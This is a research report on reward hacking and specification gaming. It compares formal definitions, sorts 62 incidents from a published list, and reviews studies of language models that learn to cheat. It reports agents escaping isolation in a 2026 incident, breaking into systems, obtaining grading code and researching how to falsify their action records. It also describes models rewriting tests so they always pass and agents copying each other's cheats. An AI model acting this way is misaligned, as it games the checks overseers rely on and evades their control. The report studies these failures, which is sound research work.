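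The robot hand that moved between the camera and an object is harder to classify. If we treat the human evaluator as the reward function, the image is its input, and the question is whether the hand changed how a grasp shows up in the image. Everitt and colleagues suggest, somewhat loosely, asking how the input would change if the relevant feature did. If the hand were in an ordinary position, putting the object into it would visibly change the image. With the hand blocking the view, the image might look much the same whether or not the hand held the object. By this standard, the hand tampered with the input.

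The same incident could instead be described as reward function tampering. The entry comes from work on learning rewards from human preferences, so the evaluator's choices also trained a reward model. If that model is the implemented reward function, the misleading image corrupted the feedback used to train it.

The same suggestion gives a strange result for the robot vacuum cleaner that drove backwards because it had no rear bumpers. Its sensors detected collisions only when it drove forwards. By reversing, the robot changed how collisions showed up in its input, though most people would probably say that it found a gap in the sensors without tampering with them. Whether reversing falls outside the "intended range" depends on what the owner had in mind, which is as hard to establish as the true reward.

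The list has another entry on Eurisko, the program that won the fleet competition, and it fits input tampering better than either of these. According to the entry, the program gained points by falsely naming itself as the author of valuable items. The rule for crediting authors stayed the same, but the record of who had made each item was false. The entry's source is a 1984 article, so the incident is older than almost everything else on the list.

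In *Qbert*, an agent triggered a bug that made the platforms blink and earned it close to a million points. In her review of the master list, Krakovna called this reward tampering and contrasted it with the boat race. She distinguished a badly designed reward function, which leads to gaming, from one that is badly implemented or embedded in the environment, which leads to tampering. The game's designers presumably never meant blinking platforms to give points, so by this standard the fault was in the implementation.

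The 2021 definition, which Krakovna helped to write, seems to exclude this case because it depends on what the agent changes, and the bug was in the game before the agent started to play. If the reward is the number of points the game adds at each step, the agent reached a state in which the game added too many points. Everitt and colleagues describe visiting such overvalued states as a gaming problem that need not involve tampering with inputs.

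The exclusion isn't certain, because the researchers who reported the bug did not know its cause. If it altered the scoring routine while the game was running, the case would resemble the *Super Mario* exploit and could count as tampering. It would also count as tampering if the reward function were defined as the whole game program and all its variables, but then almost every ordinary move would influence the reward function too. The narrower description is more sensible, and it puts *Qbert* in the same category as the boat.

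### The July 2026 incident

Krakovna wrote in the same review that there were no real examples yet of an agent gaining control of its reward channel. She thought this was probably because the agents of the time had too few available actions, and she considered such control qualitatively different from exploiting a bug. GenProg and Eurisko are possible counterexamples, because both incidents had already happened and involved interference with how a system received credit. But her statement was reasonable if "control" means being able to set the reward at will, which is much more than deleting one set of answers or falsifying a record.

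Her explanation no longer applies to the most capable agents, which can run commands on real computers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) uses the term "reward hacking" for the cheating that drove these break-ins, and illustrates the term with the boat race.

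METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that these agents worked together to find a way to fool or tamper with the automated scorer. It concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. In a later part of the incident, which METR did not investigate, agents changed evaluation settings and obtained private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

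These actions fall into different categories under the 2021 definition. Changing the settings was reward function tampering if those settings affected how the system calculated scores, since any evaluator assumes that the agents under test will leave them alone. Reading the grading code was not tampering, because it changed nothing, although it could make later tampering easier. METR also found that agents researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Falsifying records that a scorer relied on would have been input tampering.

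The incident came closer to control of a reward channel than anything on the master list, but the published accounts do not show that the agents gained that control. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports that the July 19 activity targeted automated evaluation systems but did not affect the records those systems reviewed. The agents were also taking a test, so their scores may not have been rewards used to train them. During an earlier training run, OpenAI found an agent that received a high reward for cheating. Its task was to recreate a software package, but it copied the original into its submission. This was gaming, because the agent gave the grader a real but illegitimate solution.

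The incident also shows a limit of causal influence diagrams. Most of the agents working on Hugging Face had already found the right answer to their task by cheating, but they kept going because they believed the scorer would also check whether they had found it in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and their efforts did not improve their scores. A correct diagram would have no path from the apparent method to the score, and would rule out any instrumental goal to disguise the method. The agents pursued that goal anyway because they misunderstood how the scorer worked.

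## Whether training finds the exploit

Training on an exploitable reward may still produce an agent that behaves well. An exploit exists if some available policy earns more proxy reward and less true reward than another. It is optimal if the policy with the highest proxy return uses it. It is learned if a particular training run produces a policy that uses it. The published definitions of reward hacking differ in which of these three conditions they use.

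| Claim | Definition that makes it | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The exploit exists | Hackable pair (Skalse and colleagues) | Two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders |
| The exploit is optimal | Hackable proxy (Laidlaw and colleagues); misspecified proxy (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) | The true return of the best policy under the proxy |
| A run learned the exploit | Reward hacking (Laidlaw and colleagues); a harmful update (Opryshko and colleagues) | The policies that training produced |

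An agent can learn an exploit that isn't optimal, as the robot arm that flipped the Lego brick probably did. Agents may also never find an exploit that is optimal.

An entry on the master list is evidence that one system learned an exploit. OpenAI's post shows that an agent learned to circle in the lagoon, but not how many other agents would have done so or whether circling to the end was the best available policy. The list also leaves out training runs in which an equally flawed reward did no harm, so it can't be used to estimate how often training on a flawed reward leads to an exploit.

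### Nine flawed proxies

Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt made an early attempt to measure how often agents learn exploits. Skalse and colleagues call their 2022 work the first peer-reviewed research to focus specifically on reward hacking. It used the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators that Laidlaw and colleagues later borrowed, along with the Atari game *Riverraid*. The researchers fixed a true reward for each environment and wrote nine flawed proxies by hand, of three kinds:

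- Misweighting gives the right considerations the wrong relative importance, for example by penalizing lane changes too lightly.
- An ontological error measures a different quantity for the same idea, such as average speed instead of commuting time.
- An error of scope measures the right quantity over too small an area, such as speed only near the point where cars merge.

Training on the proxy led to reward hacking in five of the nine cases. The agents did not learn to exploit the other four proxies, though these were also wrong and would almost certainly count as hackable if the test allowed every policy.

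The researchers also varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the policy network, the precision of its actions, the noise in its observations and the length of training. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. Sometimes, beyond a certain level of capability, the agent behaved in a qualitatively different way and the true reward fell sharply. In the traffic simulator, only the larger networks learned to hold cars back so that others could drive faster. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning, so the researchers proposed detecting anomalous policies as a separate problem and offered several simple detectors.

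The benchmark *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) appears to show the opposite trend. It tests coding agents on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together. Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the less capable models did much worse on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap.

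That name is too strong, because an agent that honestly tries to build a database and fails to make its parts work together will also show a gap. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) warns that ordinary mistakes can make a program pass visible tests and fail hidden ones. Some of the SpecBench cases were clearly exploits, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. But because the gap includes both exploits and poor engineering, a smaller gap in stronger models doesn't contradict the 2022 result. More searching didn't remove the gap, and in several settings the worst cases grew as the search went on.

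### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. In reinforcement learning, it predicts that training on an imperfect proxy will first increase the true reward and then reduce it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, using small artificial environments that included grids, trees and problems with random transitions. For each environment, they drew two random reward functions and treated one as the true reward. They made ten proxies by blending the two in different proportions, then optimized each proxy with increasing pressure, from nearly random behavior to the best policy for that proxy.

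The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 data points. This rate is not a forecast for real projects, because no designer wrote these rewards. Nearly all of these reward pairs would be hackable if every policy were allowed, yet about four in five showed no such fall, which illustrates that training can fail to reach an exploit that exists.

Their explanation uses visit counts. The visit counts of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each corner is a deterministic policy. The proxy and the true reward are directions in this space, and training moves roughly in the available direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the two are less than 90 degrees apart, the true reward rises at first. When training reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and move along the face, which may lower the true reward.

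The boat race shows how this works if each run is a single choice. Suppose finishing scores 10 points, circling 12 and idling 0. The true reward is one point for finishing. The boat begins by choosing at random, and training adjusts its choices in the direction that raises the expected score fastest.

| Stage of training | Chance of idling | Chance of finishing | Chance of circling | Average score |
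|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 7.3 |
| Idling disappears | 0% | 45% | 55% | 11.1 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 12 |

At first, the boat raises its score fastest by idling less, so it circles more often and also finishes more often, even though the score slightly favors circling. Once it has stopped idling, it can raise its score only by circling instead of finishing, and the true return falls from 0.45 to 0. Someone who watched only early training would have concluded that the score was a good proxy. With the scores used earlier, 10 for finishing and 60 for circling, the chance of finishing would have fallen from the start, so the early evidence would have been less misleading even though that proxy is more flawed.

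### Stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues turn this geometry into a rule for when to stop. The designer supplies an angle θ, an upper limit on how far the proxy could be from the true reward. Training stops before the next step if

[J_proxy(next) − J_proxy(now)] / ‖F(next) − F(now)‖ < sin(θ) · ‖R‖.

F is a policy's visit counts, and ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy reward vector after removing any part that can't affect how policies rank. The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in behavior. When the gain falls below the threshold, further training would make the policy score worse on some reward function within the angle θ of the proxy.

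In the boat example, the two rewards are about 69 degrees apart and ‖R‖ is about 9.1, so the threshold is 8.5. The score rises by 9.1 per unit while the boat is giving up idling, but by only 1.4 afterwards, so the rule stops training at the peak. It would also stop there with a limit of 10 degrees, although the guarantee requires a limit at least as large as the real angle. A designer who believed the rewards were within 5 degrees of each other would let training continue until the boat only circled.

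Even if training stops at the peak, the boat finishes fewer than half of its races. In the experiments, the stopping rule prevented a fall in true reward every time, but it lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses this much because it stops early enough to prevent a fall in every possible true reward within the angle, and most of those would have kept rising.

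The rule also needs information that designers rarely have. Visit counts are hard to estimate in a large environment. The angle depends on the unknown true reward, although Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgments or from the amount of data used to learn the proxy. Nobody recorded either quantity for the incidents on the master list, so we can't use the rule to determine when OpenAI should have stopped training its boat-racing agent.

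### Where training starts

A language model does not begin reinforcement learning by choosing at random. It already finds some outputs far more likely than others, and this affects which exploits it learns. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze policy gradient, the usual way of training language models by reinforcement. The method raises the probability of outputs that earn more than the current average. In its simplest form, the score that determines an output's probability changes at the rate

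π(y) · [r(y) − V],

where π(y) is the present probability of output y, r(y) is its proxy reward and V is the average proxy reward. An output that the model hardly ever produces therefore gains very slowly, however well it pays.

Suppose the boat initially finishes half the time, idles 49 percent of the time and circles 1 percent of the time. The average score is 5.12. The rate is 0.5 × 4.88 = 2.44 for finishing but only 0.01 × 6.88 = 0.07 for circling. Training will therefore concentrate on finishing, and once finishing is nearly certain, progress toward circling almost stops. The boat might never learn the exploit in a training run of ordinary length, even though circling is optimal.

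Shang and colleagues call an error in the reward benign if it makes almost no difference to training. They prove that if the proxy and the true reward differ only on sufficiently improbable outputs, training on either gives nearly the same policy. The guarantee weakens quickly with training time. With outputs represented by vectors of length 1 and an error of size 1, the theorem guarantees that the two policies stay within 1 percent of each other for one unit of time only if the affected outputs start with a total probability below about one in a million. For two units, the limit is about one in 25 billion. Longer training may still leave the exploit undiscovered, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will.

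Reward errors can even help training. Policy gradient can keep a model producing a mediocre but likely output for an arbitrarily long time, even when a better one exists. Giving the mediocre output an undeservedly low reward steers the model away from it. For the same reason, rewarding partly correct answers can be harmful if the model is much more likely to produce them than fully correct ones. The Lego arm's partial reward for grasping may have had a similar effect.

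The proofs assume a single prompt, a simple kind of policy and exact calculation of each update. They do allow outputs to influence one another through shared features, so training can make an exploit more likely by rewarding a similar output. In experiments, Shang and colleagues found that measures of reward quality based on their categories usually predict a trained model's performance better than standard accuracy does, though the correlation is sometimes weak.

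### A few examples of cheating

Countdown-Code tests the effect of the starting point directly. In each task, a language model must write an arithmetic expression that uses each of several given numbers once to reach a target. The model can edit both the file that contains the problem and the file that contains the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem, which a program can check exactly. Khalifa and colleagues count an attempt as reward hacking when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0.

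Correct answers and cheating both always pass the test, so an agent that solves every problem honestly gets the same maximum proxy return as one that cheats every time. Maximizing the proxy therefore doesn't require cheating. The pair of rewards is still hackable, because always cheating gets a higher proxy return than honestly solving half the problems.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models by reinforcement learning on the proxy, plus a small reward for correct formatting. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the actual task. The researchers then took models that had not cheated, fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and repeated the reinforcement learning. The solutions included every one that passed the test, and about 1.2 percent of them, fewer than 200, passed by cheating. o4-mini occasionally cheated without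 being asked to when it couldn't find an answer.

After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated, so a check at that point would probably have found little wrong. During reinforcement learning, several of them quickly began to cheat more. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96 percent of problems, while some smaller models stayed below 20 percent and Llama3.1-8B hardly cheated at all. When the researchers removed the cheating examples from the fine-tuning data and retrained Qwen2.5-7B, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78 percent of problems.

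This fits the analysis of policy gradient, since even a few examples could make cheating likely enough for training to reinforce it. The fine-tuning also affected which exploit the model learned. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the test so it always passed, while a smaller model that had learned to cheat without any examples changed the target number to one it could reach.

To check that the proportion of cheating mattered rather than the amount of data, the researchers fine-tuned three smaller models on sets of exactly 2,000 solutions, with 5, 10 or 20 percent cheating. The models began cheating later at 5 percent than at the higher levels. Llama3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80 percent of the time at every level, so the proportion affected only how soon it learned the exploit. The other two models also ended up cheating less at 5 percent.

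The models had learned to cheat in more than one way. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's apparently successful solutions that relied on cheating rose from 3 percent before any of this training to 38 percent after it. The model used a different method here, writing in the answers that the visible tests expected. An AI judge identified these cases, and its agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial.

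### Reasoning models

Outsiders seldom know what a commercial model's training rewarded. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* instead tests finished models in eight settings that the models probably did not see in training. In one, a model acting as a salesperson can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer service model can choose not to send customers who seem angry the link for rating its work.

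To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, the researchers compared four pairs of openly available models, each with one model from before the training and one from after. In every pair, the later model exploited the tasks more often, by 32 to 170 percent. The increase was smallest in a pair whose earlier model had already learned from other models' written reasoning. On average, the exploit rate rose by 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others, which makes sense if the training consisted largely of mathematics and code.

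Part of the increase may come from greater skill, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to exploit anything. The comparison also does not establish whether training had rewarded exploits or whether the models began exploiting tasks after learning to reason in legitimate ways. Countdown-Code can separate these possibilities because it recorded both rewards throughout training.

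More reasoning had a weaker effect. All six models in this comparison exploited the tasks more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Each model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced the rate. The two Claude models in the test exploited tasks at least as often with no reasoning as with a lot.

The researchers also gave models an honest way to give up on impossible tasks. In a data-entry setting with a missing assignment, telling models to skip anything they couldn't do brought the exploit rate below 3 percent for every model except Grok 4, which fell to 7 percent. In the coding settings, a command for giving up worked less well. Overall, the option greatly reduced exploits for OpenAI and xAI models, but made little difference or slightly increased them for the others. The exploit was available with or without the option, so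 what changed was how often models used it.

### Cheating that spreads without training

A model can also pick up an exploit after training has ended. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, all running on released models with fixed weights. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test accepted only a wrong answer. Their instructions forbade them to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. Correct programs always failed the faulty test, so only cheating could earn full marks, unlike in Countdown-Code.

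When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams whose members could read each other's submissions, 94 percent of those who saw a cheat labeled as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. The model, instructions and faulty test were the same, so a definition that compares rewards would not distinguish these situations, despite the large difference in behavior.

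Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. In another, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96 to 68 percent. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission and provides a working method. The rejected cheats gave no permission, so the cheating that followed them supports the idea that agents copy a method.

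Agents sometimes cheated without an example to follow. When agents working alone were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and were not told this. That statement describes the proxy reward, so some agents apparently needed only to know how the system would score them.

In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, particularly before the system had accepted a cheat. In one test without acceptance labels, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two warnings.

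Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The high rates therefore don't apply to AI agents in general.

### Weighting an exploit by its probability

Skalse and colleagues suggested a version of their definition that ignores differences in true return no larger than some ε, and a probabilistic version based on how many policies the two rewards rank in opposite orders. They noted that the probabilistic version would seem to require assumptions about the chance of encountering each policy, and left the details to future work.

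Counting pairs shows why those assumptions are necessary. Among idling, finishing and circling, the rewards rank one pair out of three differently, or 33 percent. If the list instead contains ten equally good ways to finish, they rank ten pairs out of 66 differently, or 15 percent, even though the agent is no less likely to circle.

A more useful measure would start, as Moya and colleagues do, from the policies that training produces. If π₁, π₂ and so on are the policies saved during a run, one could define hackability as the probability that, for some earlier policy i and later policy j,

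J_proxy(π_j) > J_proxy(π_i) and J_true(π_j) < J_true(π_i) − ε.

The probability is taken over repeated training runs with the same method, environment and distribution of starting points. This combines both proposals from Skalse and colleagues and makes hackability a prediction about learning. Estimating it would require training many agents, saving their policies during training and measuring both rewards for each policy.

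Showing that training rarely finds an exploit takes many training runs. If an exploit appears in none of five runs, the number that Laidlaw and colleagues used, the true rate could still be as high as 45 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a rate of 1 percent takes about 300 runs without an exploit, which is feasible for a gridworld but not for a large language model.

An estimate would also apply only to the conditions under which it was made. A larger network might find an exploit that smaller ones missed, as happened in the 2022 traffic simulator. In Countdown-Code, fewer than 200 bad examples changed the outcome. For agents that work together, the conditions would have to include what they can see of each other's work.

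A search that takes less compute than training can at least find candidate exploits. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used language models to rewrite another model's instructions repeatedly, keeping versions that raised a deliberately flawed reward. Reinforcement learning on the same tasks needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model being trained. The instructions that led to frequent hacking often described the exploit in plain words, so a designer could read them before starting a full training run. But in most experiments, Biddulph and Carroll told the rewriting model to look for exploits, so how often it found one is a poor guide to how often reinforcement learning would.

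## Scoring the whole list

So far, the definitions have been tested on entries chosen because they were instructive or awkward. Applying them to all 62 entries in the April 2024 copy of *Specification Gaming Examples* shows how much of the list each definition covers. The sorting and the verdicts are this report's own, and others could reasonably classify about a dozen entries differently.

### Seven classes of entry

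The classes depend on what made the exploit possible, not on how the behavior looked.

| Class | Number | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Reward omits or misweights what the designer wanted | 22 | Bicycle, Block moving, Boat race, Dying to Teleport, Evolved creatures (falling, pole vaulting), Football, Go pass, Lego stacking, Line following robot, Long legs, Minitaur, Oscillator, Overkill, Pancake, Pinball nudging, Playing dumb, Program repair (sorting), Road Runner, Roomba, Soccer, Tetris pass |
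| Fault in a simulator, game or hardware | 20 | Aircraft landing, Ceiling, Evolved creatures (clapping, floor collisions, self-intersection, suffocation, twitching), Half Cheetah spinning, Hide-and-seek, Impossible superposition, Indolent Cannibals, Montezuma's Revenge (key, room), Player Disappearance, Qbert (cliff, million), Sonic, Superweapons, Walking up walls, Wall Sensor Stack |
| Flaw in a learned reward or learned model | 8 | Goal classifiers, Model-based planner, Reward modeling (Hero, Montezuma, Pong, Private Eye), Robot hand, World Models |
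| Interference with scoring or opponents | 4 | Eurisko (authorship), Program repair (files), Strategy game beta testing, Tic-tac-toe memory bomb |
| Leaked information used in place of the task | 3 | CycleGAN steganography, Data order (mushrooms), Timing attack |
| Intended outcome arguably achieved | 4 | Eurisko (fleet), Gripper, Logic gate, Running gaits |
| Sign error | 1 | Text generator |

Most incidents in the largest class resemble the boat race. A soccer robot earned extra reward for touching the ball, so it vibrated against the ball. An agent learning to ride a bicycle earned reward for approaching a goal but lost nothing for moving away, so it rode in circles around the goal. A simulated robot cook threw its pancake as high as possible to maximize the pancake's time off the ground.

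In the four "Reward modeling" entries, a model trained on people's judgments supplied the reward in an Atari game, and the agent learned behavior that the model wrongly scored as success. In *Hero*, for example, the agent fired shots that barely missed a spider.

The programs in the entry "Strategy game beta testing" were more likely to be "killed" if they lost, and several evolved ways to crash the game. The tic-tac-toe entry comes from a 1997 university class, where students' programs competed on an infinitely large board. Lehman and colleagues explain that one evolved player requested a move on a square extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and forfeited.

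### The verdicts

Each verdict requires a true reward, an environment and some policies to compare. The true reward is the goal that the entry or its source suggests, stated generally. The environment is the one the system ran in, including its bugs. The three policies are doing the task well, attempting it clumsily, and the recorded behavior. The clumsy attempt is included because a perfect performance sometimes scores as well as the exploit.

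An entry gets a "yes" under the ranking definition from Skalse and colleagues if the recorded behavior beats an honest policy on the proxy but does worse on the true reward. For the definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, the reference policy is a competent performer who makes ordinary mistakes. This assumption is generous, because almost no entry describes such a performer. An entry gets a "yes" under the tampering definition if the system improperly influenced its reward function or that function's inputs. "Unclear" means the answer depends on a missing fact or on a choice between reasonable ways to formalize the problem.

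| Class | Ranking | Reference policy | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward omits or misweights (22) | 22 yes | 22 yes | 20 no, 2 unclear |
| Simulator, game or hardware fault (20) | 6 yes, 7 no, 7 unclear | 6 yes, 7 no, 7 unclear | 15 no, 5 unclear |
| Learned reward or model (8) | 6 yes, 2 no | 6 yes, 2 no | 1 yes, 7 no |
| Interference (4) | 4 yes | 4 yes | 2 yes, 1 no, 1 unclear |
| Leaked information (3) | 1 yes, 2 unclear | 1 yes, 2 unclear | 3 no |
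| Arguably achieved (4) | 4 unclear | 4 unclear | 4 no |
| Sign error (1) | 1 yes | 1 no | 1 no |
| All entries (62) | 40 yes, 9 no, 13 unclear | 39 yes, 10 no, 13 unclear | 3 yes, 51 no, 8 unclear |

The ranking and reference-policy definitions agree on every entry except the text generator, whose reversed reward was never a reasonable proxy. They agree partly because the rules gave both definitions the same true rewards and used a charitable reference policy. The perfect result in the largest class is also unsurprising, because an entry belongs there only if its reward differs from its goal.

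The ranking definition rejects nine entries: clapping, floor collisions, self-intersection, twitching, walking up walls, Sonic, hide-and-seek, World Models and the model-based planner. In all nine, the system arguably earned the right reward in a faulty environment. This shared mechanism suggests that the definition is too narrow.

The ranking definition still covers six of the 20 entries that involve faults, because the reward and the goal differ inside the faulty environment. In "Wall Sensor Stack", a robot was supposed to stack two blocks so that one stayed in contact with a sensor on the wall. The robot found a precise way to press against the sensor that kept the sensor active after contact ended. The reward depended on the sensor but the goal was a stack, so the definition applies without reference to real physics. The other five entries are the creature on the ceiling, the superimposed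 carbon atoms, the treasure room in *Montezuma's Revenge* and both exploits in *Qbert*.

Seven more entries in this class are unclear. Two involve overflow errors, which may have affected the simulated motion or only the score. The reappearing key may be an intended feature, and the hockey entry has no definite objective. Suffocation, Indolent Cannibals and Superweapons have no known reward, so no definition based on rewards can classify them. The remaining unclear cases are the mushrooms and the timing attack, whose classification depends on how one writes the problem, and the four entries in which someone may have wanted the outcome.

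Only three entries clearly meet the tampering definition: the deleted answer files, Eurisko's false claims of authorship and the robot hand that blocked the camera. The definition is meant for a narrower problem, so the low count is not a flaw. Eight more entries are unclear: the three with no known reward, the robot vacuum cleaner, the organisms that played dead, the million-point *Qbert* exploit, the wall sensor and the crashed strategy games. Even if all eight were tampering, the definition would cover only 11 of the 62 entries.

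### Doubtful placements

Sources describe the cause of some entries differently. According to the list, the *Qbert* agent that lured an opponent off a cliff earned enough points for an extra life, and repeated this forever. That would be an ordinary scoring loophole, like the boat's lagoon. But Lehman and colleagues, who include two of the researchers involved, attribute it to a known bug in which the game didn't count the agent's own death as a lost life, which puts it among the faults.

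"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" attributes the superimposed carbon atoms to a badly specified fitness function, while the list attributes them to the physics model. Both descriptions are fair, because the model of forces between atoms supplied the fitness score. When the physicists corrected the model, evolution exploited a different gap in it and broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

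Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between flaws in the reward and flaws in the environment "necessarily fuzzy". In their chapter on the subject, they put three incidents from the list under reward flaws (the boat, the robot hand and CycleGAN) and three under environment flaws (hide-and-seek, World Models and the oscillator).

The oscillator's place in this sorting is the most open to dispute. The researchers wanted a steady signal at 25 kilohertz, but their score gave some credit for any output, even noise. An oscilloscope showed that the winning circuit's frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit failed a direct measurement of the stated goal, so the score seems to be at fault. But the circuit relied on radio signals from nearby computers, so it could also belong with the environment faults or the leaked information.

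CycleGAN is a pair of neural networks that learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and back again. Training penalized differences between the original photograph and the restored one. The network that drew the maps learned to hide details of the photograph in them as faint noise. In one case, black dots on a white roof reappeared in the restored photograph, although the map showed only plain gray there. The entry counts as a leak because the second network received information that the visible map did not contain. Dharna and colleagues blame the training objective, with equally good reason.

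Other entries could also be classified differently. The robot arm that slid a table instead of a block may have exploited a fault in the environment, which should have fixed the table in place. The missing hockey player could count as interference with an opponent, and the robot hand as interference with scoring. The organisms that played dead relied on unchanging test inputs, which resembles a leak. Depending on these choices, the flawed rewards class has 19 to 25 entries and the faults class has 16 to 25, so either could be the largest.

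### How the counts move

Moving an entry to another class often leaves its verdict the same. Changing the true reward or the policies has a larger effect.

| Change to the ranking test | Yes verdicts out of 62 |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Compare the exploit only with a flawless performance | 34 or fewer |
| Treat a high score as the goal in eight video-game entries | 32 |
| Make both of these changes | 26 or fewer |
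| Count every unclear entry as a yes | 53 |
| Add an accurate second environment for the nine rejected entries | 49 |

Without the clumsy attempt, at least six verdicts become "no". A correct repair would have passed GenProg's tests as well as either of its tricks did. A flawless performance would also have scored at least as well as the exploit in the entries on the Lego block, the wall sensor, the line-following robot and the four-legged Minitaur, which had to carry a ball without dropping it. Minitaur trapped the ball in a leg joint, but balancing it would have satisfied the rule at least as well.

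How to classify eight of the game entries depends on what the researchers wanted. These are Dying to Teleport, Overkill, Pinball nudging, Road Runner, Tetris pass, the *Montezuma's Revenge* treasure room and both *Qbert* entries. The boat race is not included because OpenAI said it wanted the boat to finish. Lehman and colleagues report that the *Qbert* bug raised the best published score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. A researcher comparing algorithms by score might consider this a success, in which case the proxy and the true reward are the same. The later copy, *Goal Misgeneralisation*, gives intended goals such as playing "in a human-like manner", but the April copy doesn't.

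The reference-policy count is even less stable. If we accept a reference policy only for commercial video games, where human players are an obvious choice, the number of yes verdicts drops from 39 to 13 and the other 26 become unclear. If a high score is also the goal in the eight game entries, only five yes verdicts are left, for the boat and the four "Reward modeling" entries. Human players might be a sensible reference for some other tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, but evolved creatures and simulated robots have no equivalent.

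Using the later copy changes the ranking result less. That copy drops the mushroom and vacuum cleaner entries and adds nine others. Three of the nine get a yes: the summarizer trained only on ROUGE, a search for drug-like molecules that found unrealistic ones with high computed scores, and an image generator that wrote the words "five tigers" instead of drawing them. The other six are unclear, including a simulated walker that moved at the target speed on one leg. The totals are 42 yes, 9 no and 18 unclear out of 69. The share of unclear entries rises from 21 to 26 percent, mainly because the language-model entries contain so little information about the reward.

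### A list with no negative cases

A high count on this list is easy to get because the list contains only hacks. A definition under which every system is a reward hacker would score 62 out of 62, higher than all three definitions tested here.

The list provides an estimate of how often a definition gives a yes for hacks, but not of how often it gives a yes for harmless projects. This limits what a designer can learn from a yes verdict. Suppose that one project in ten ends in a hack and that a definition gives a yes for 65 percent of hacks, about the rate for the ranking test. If it also gives a yes for 60 percent of harmless projects, a yes raises the probability of a hack from 10 percent to only about 11 percent. If it gives a yes for just 5 percent of harmless projects, the probability rises to 59 percent.

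The second rate may well be high when the test allows every policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, cites Skalse and colleagues for the view that most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree.

Some of the surprises in the collection by Lehman and colleagues were not hacks, and these can serve as a rough check. In one experiment, digital organisms followed a trail of nutrients and lost points for leaving it. They could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best to take one step too many. One organism evolved a way to count its steps and stopped exactly at the end. In another experiment, robots that had to drive toward a light did so by spinning or by driving in reverse. Spinning worked at higher speeds than the standard design and coped better with differences between robots, although it looked inefficient.

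Under the same rules as before, all three definitions correctly exclude both cases, because the researchers rewarded what they wanted and got it. But these cases are easy. A harder test would use flawed rewards that did no harm, which stories about surprises rarely include. DeepMind's collection of goal misgeneralization examples is useful for a different check, since the specification was correct in those failures. Matched clean sessions, such as those in the benchmark from Quan and colleagues, come closer to the missing negative cases.

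The entries in which someone may have wanted the outcome can't fill this gap either, because their status is disputed and the list treats them inconsistently. It includes the robot arm that forced open its disabled gripper but omits a similar arm, also described by Lehman and colleagues, whose main motor a bug had disabled. That arm reached its target by repeatedly turning its elbow slowly away and whipping it back, which swung the whole robot toward the target. Like the arm with the disabled gripper, it achieved the literal goal in a way the researchers hadn't intended.

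### How incidents reach the list

An incident reaches the list only if someone noticed it, understood it, thought it worth reporting, and then either submitted it or included it in an earlier collection. Each step favors certain kinds of cases.

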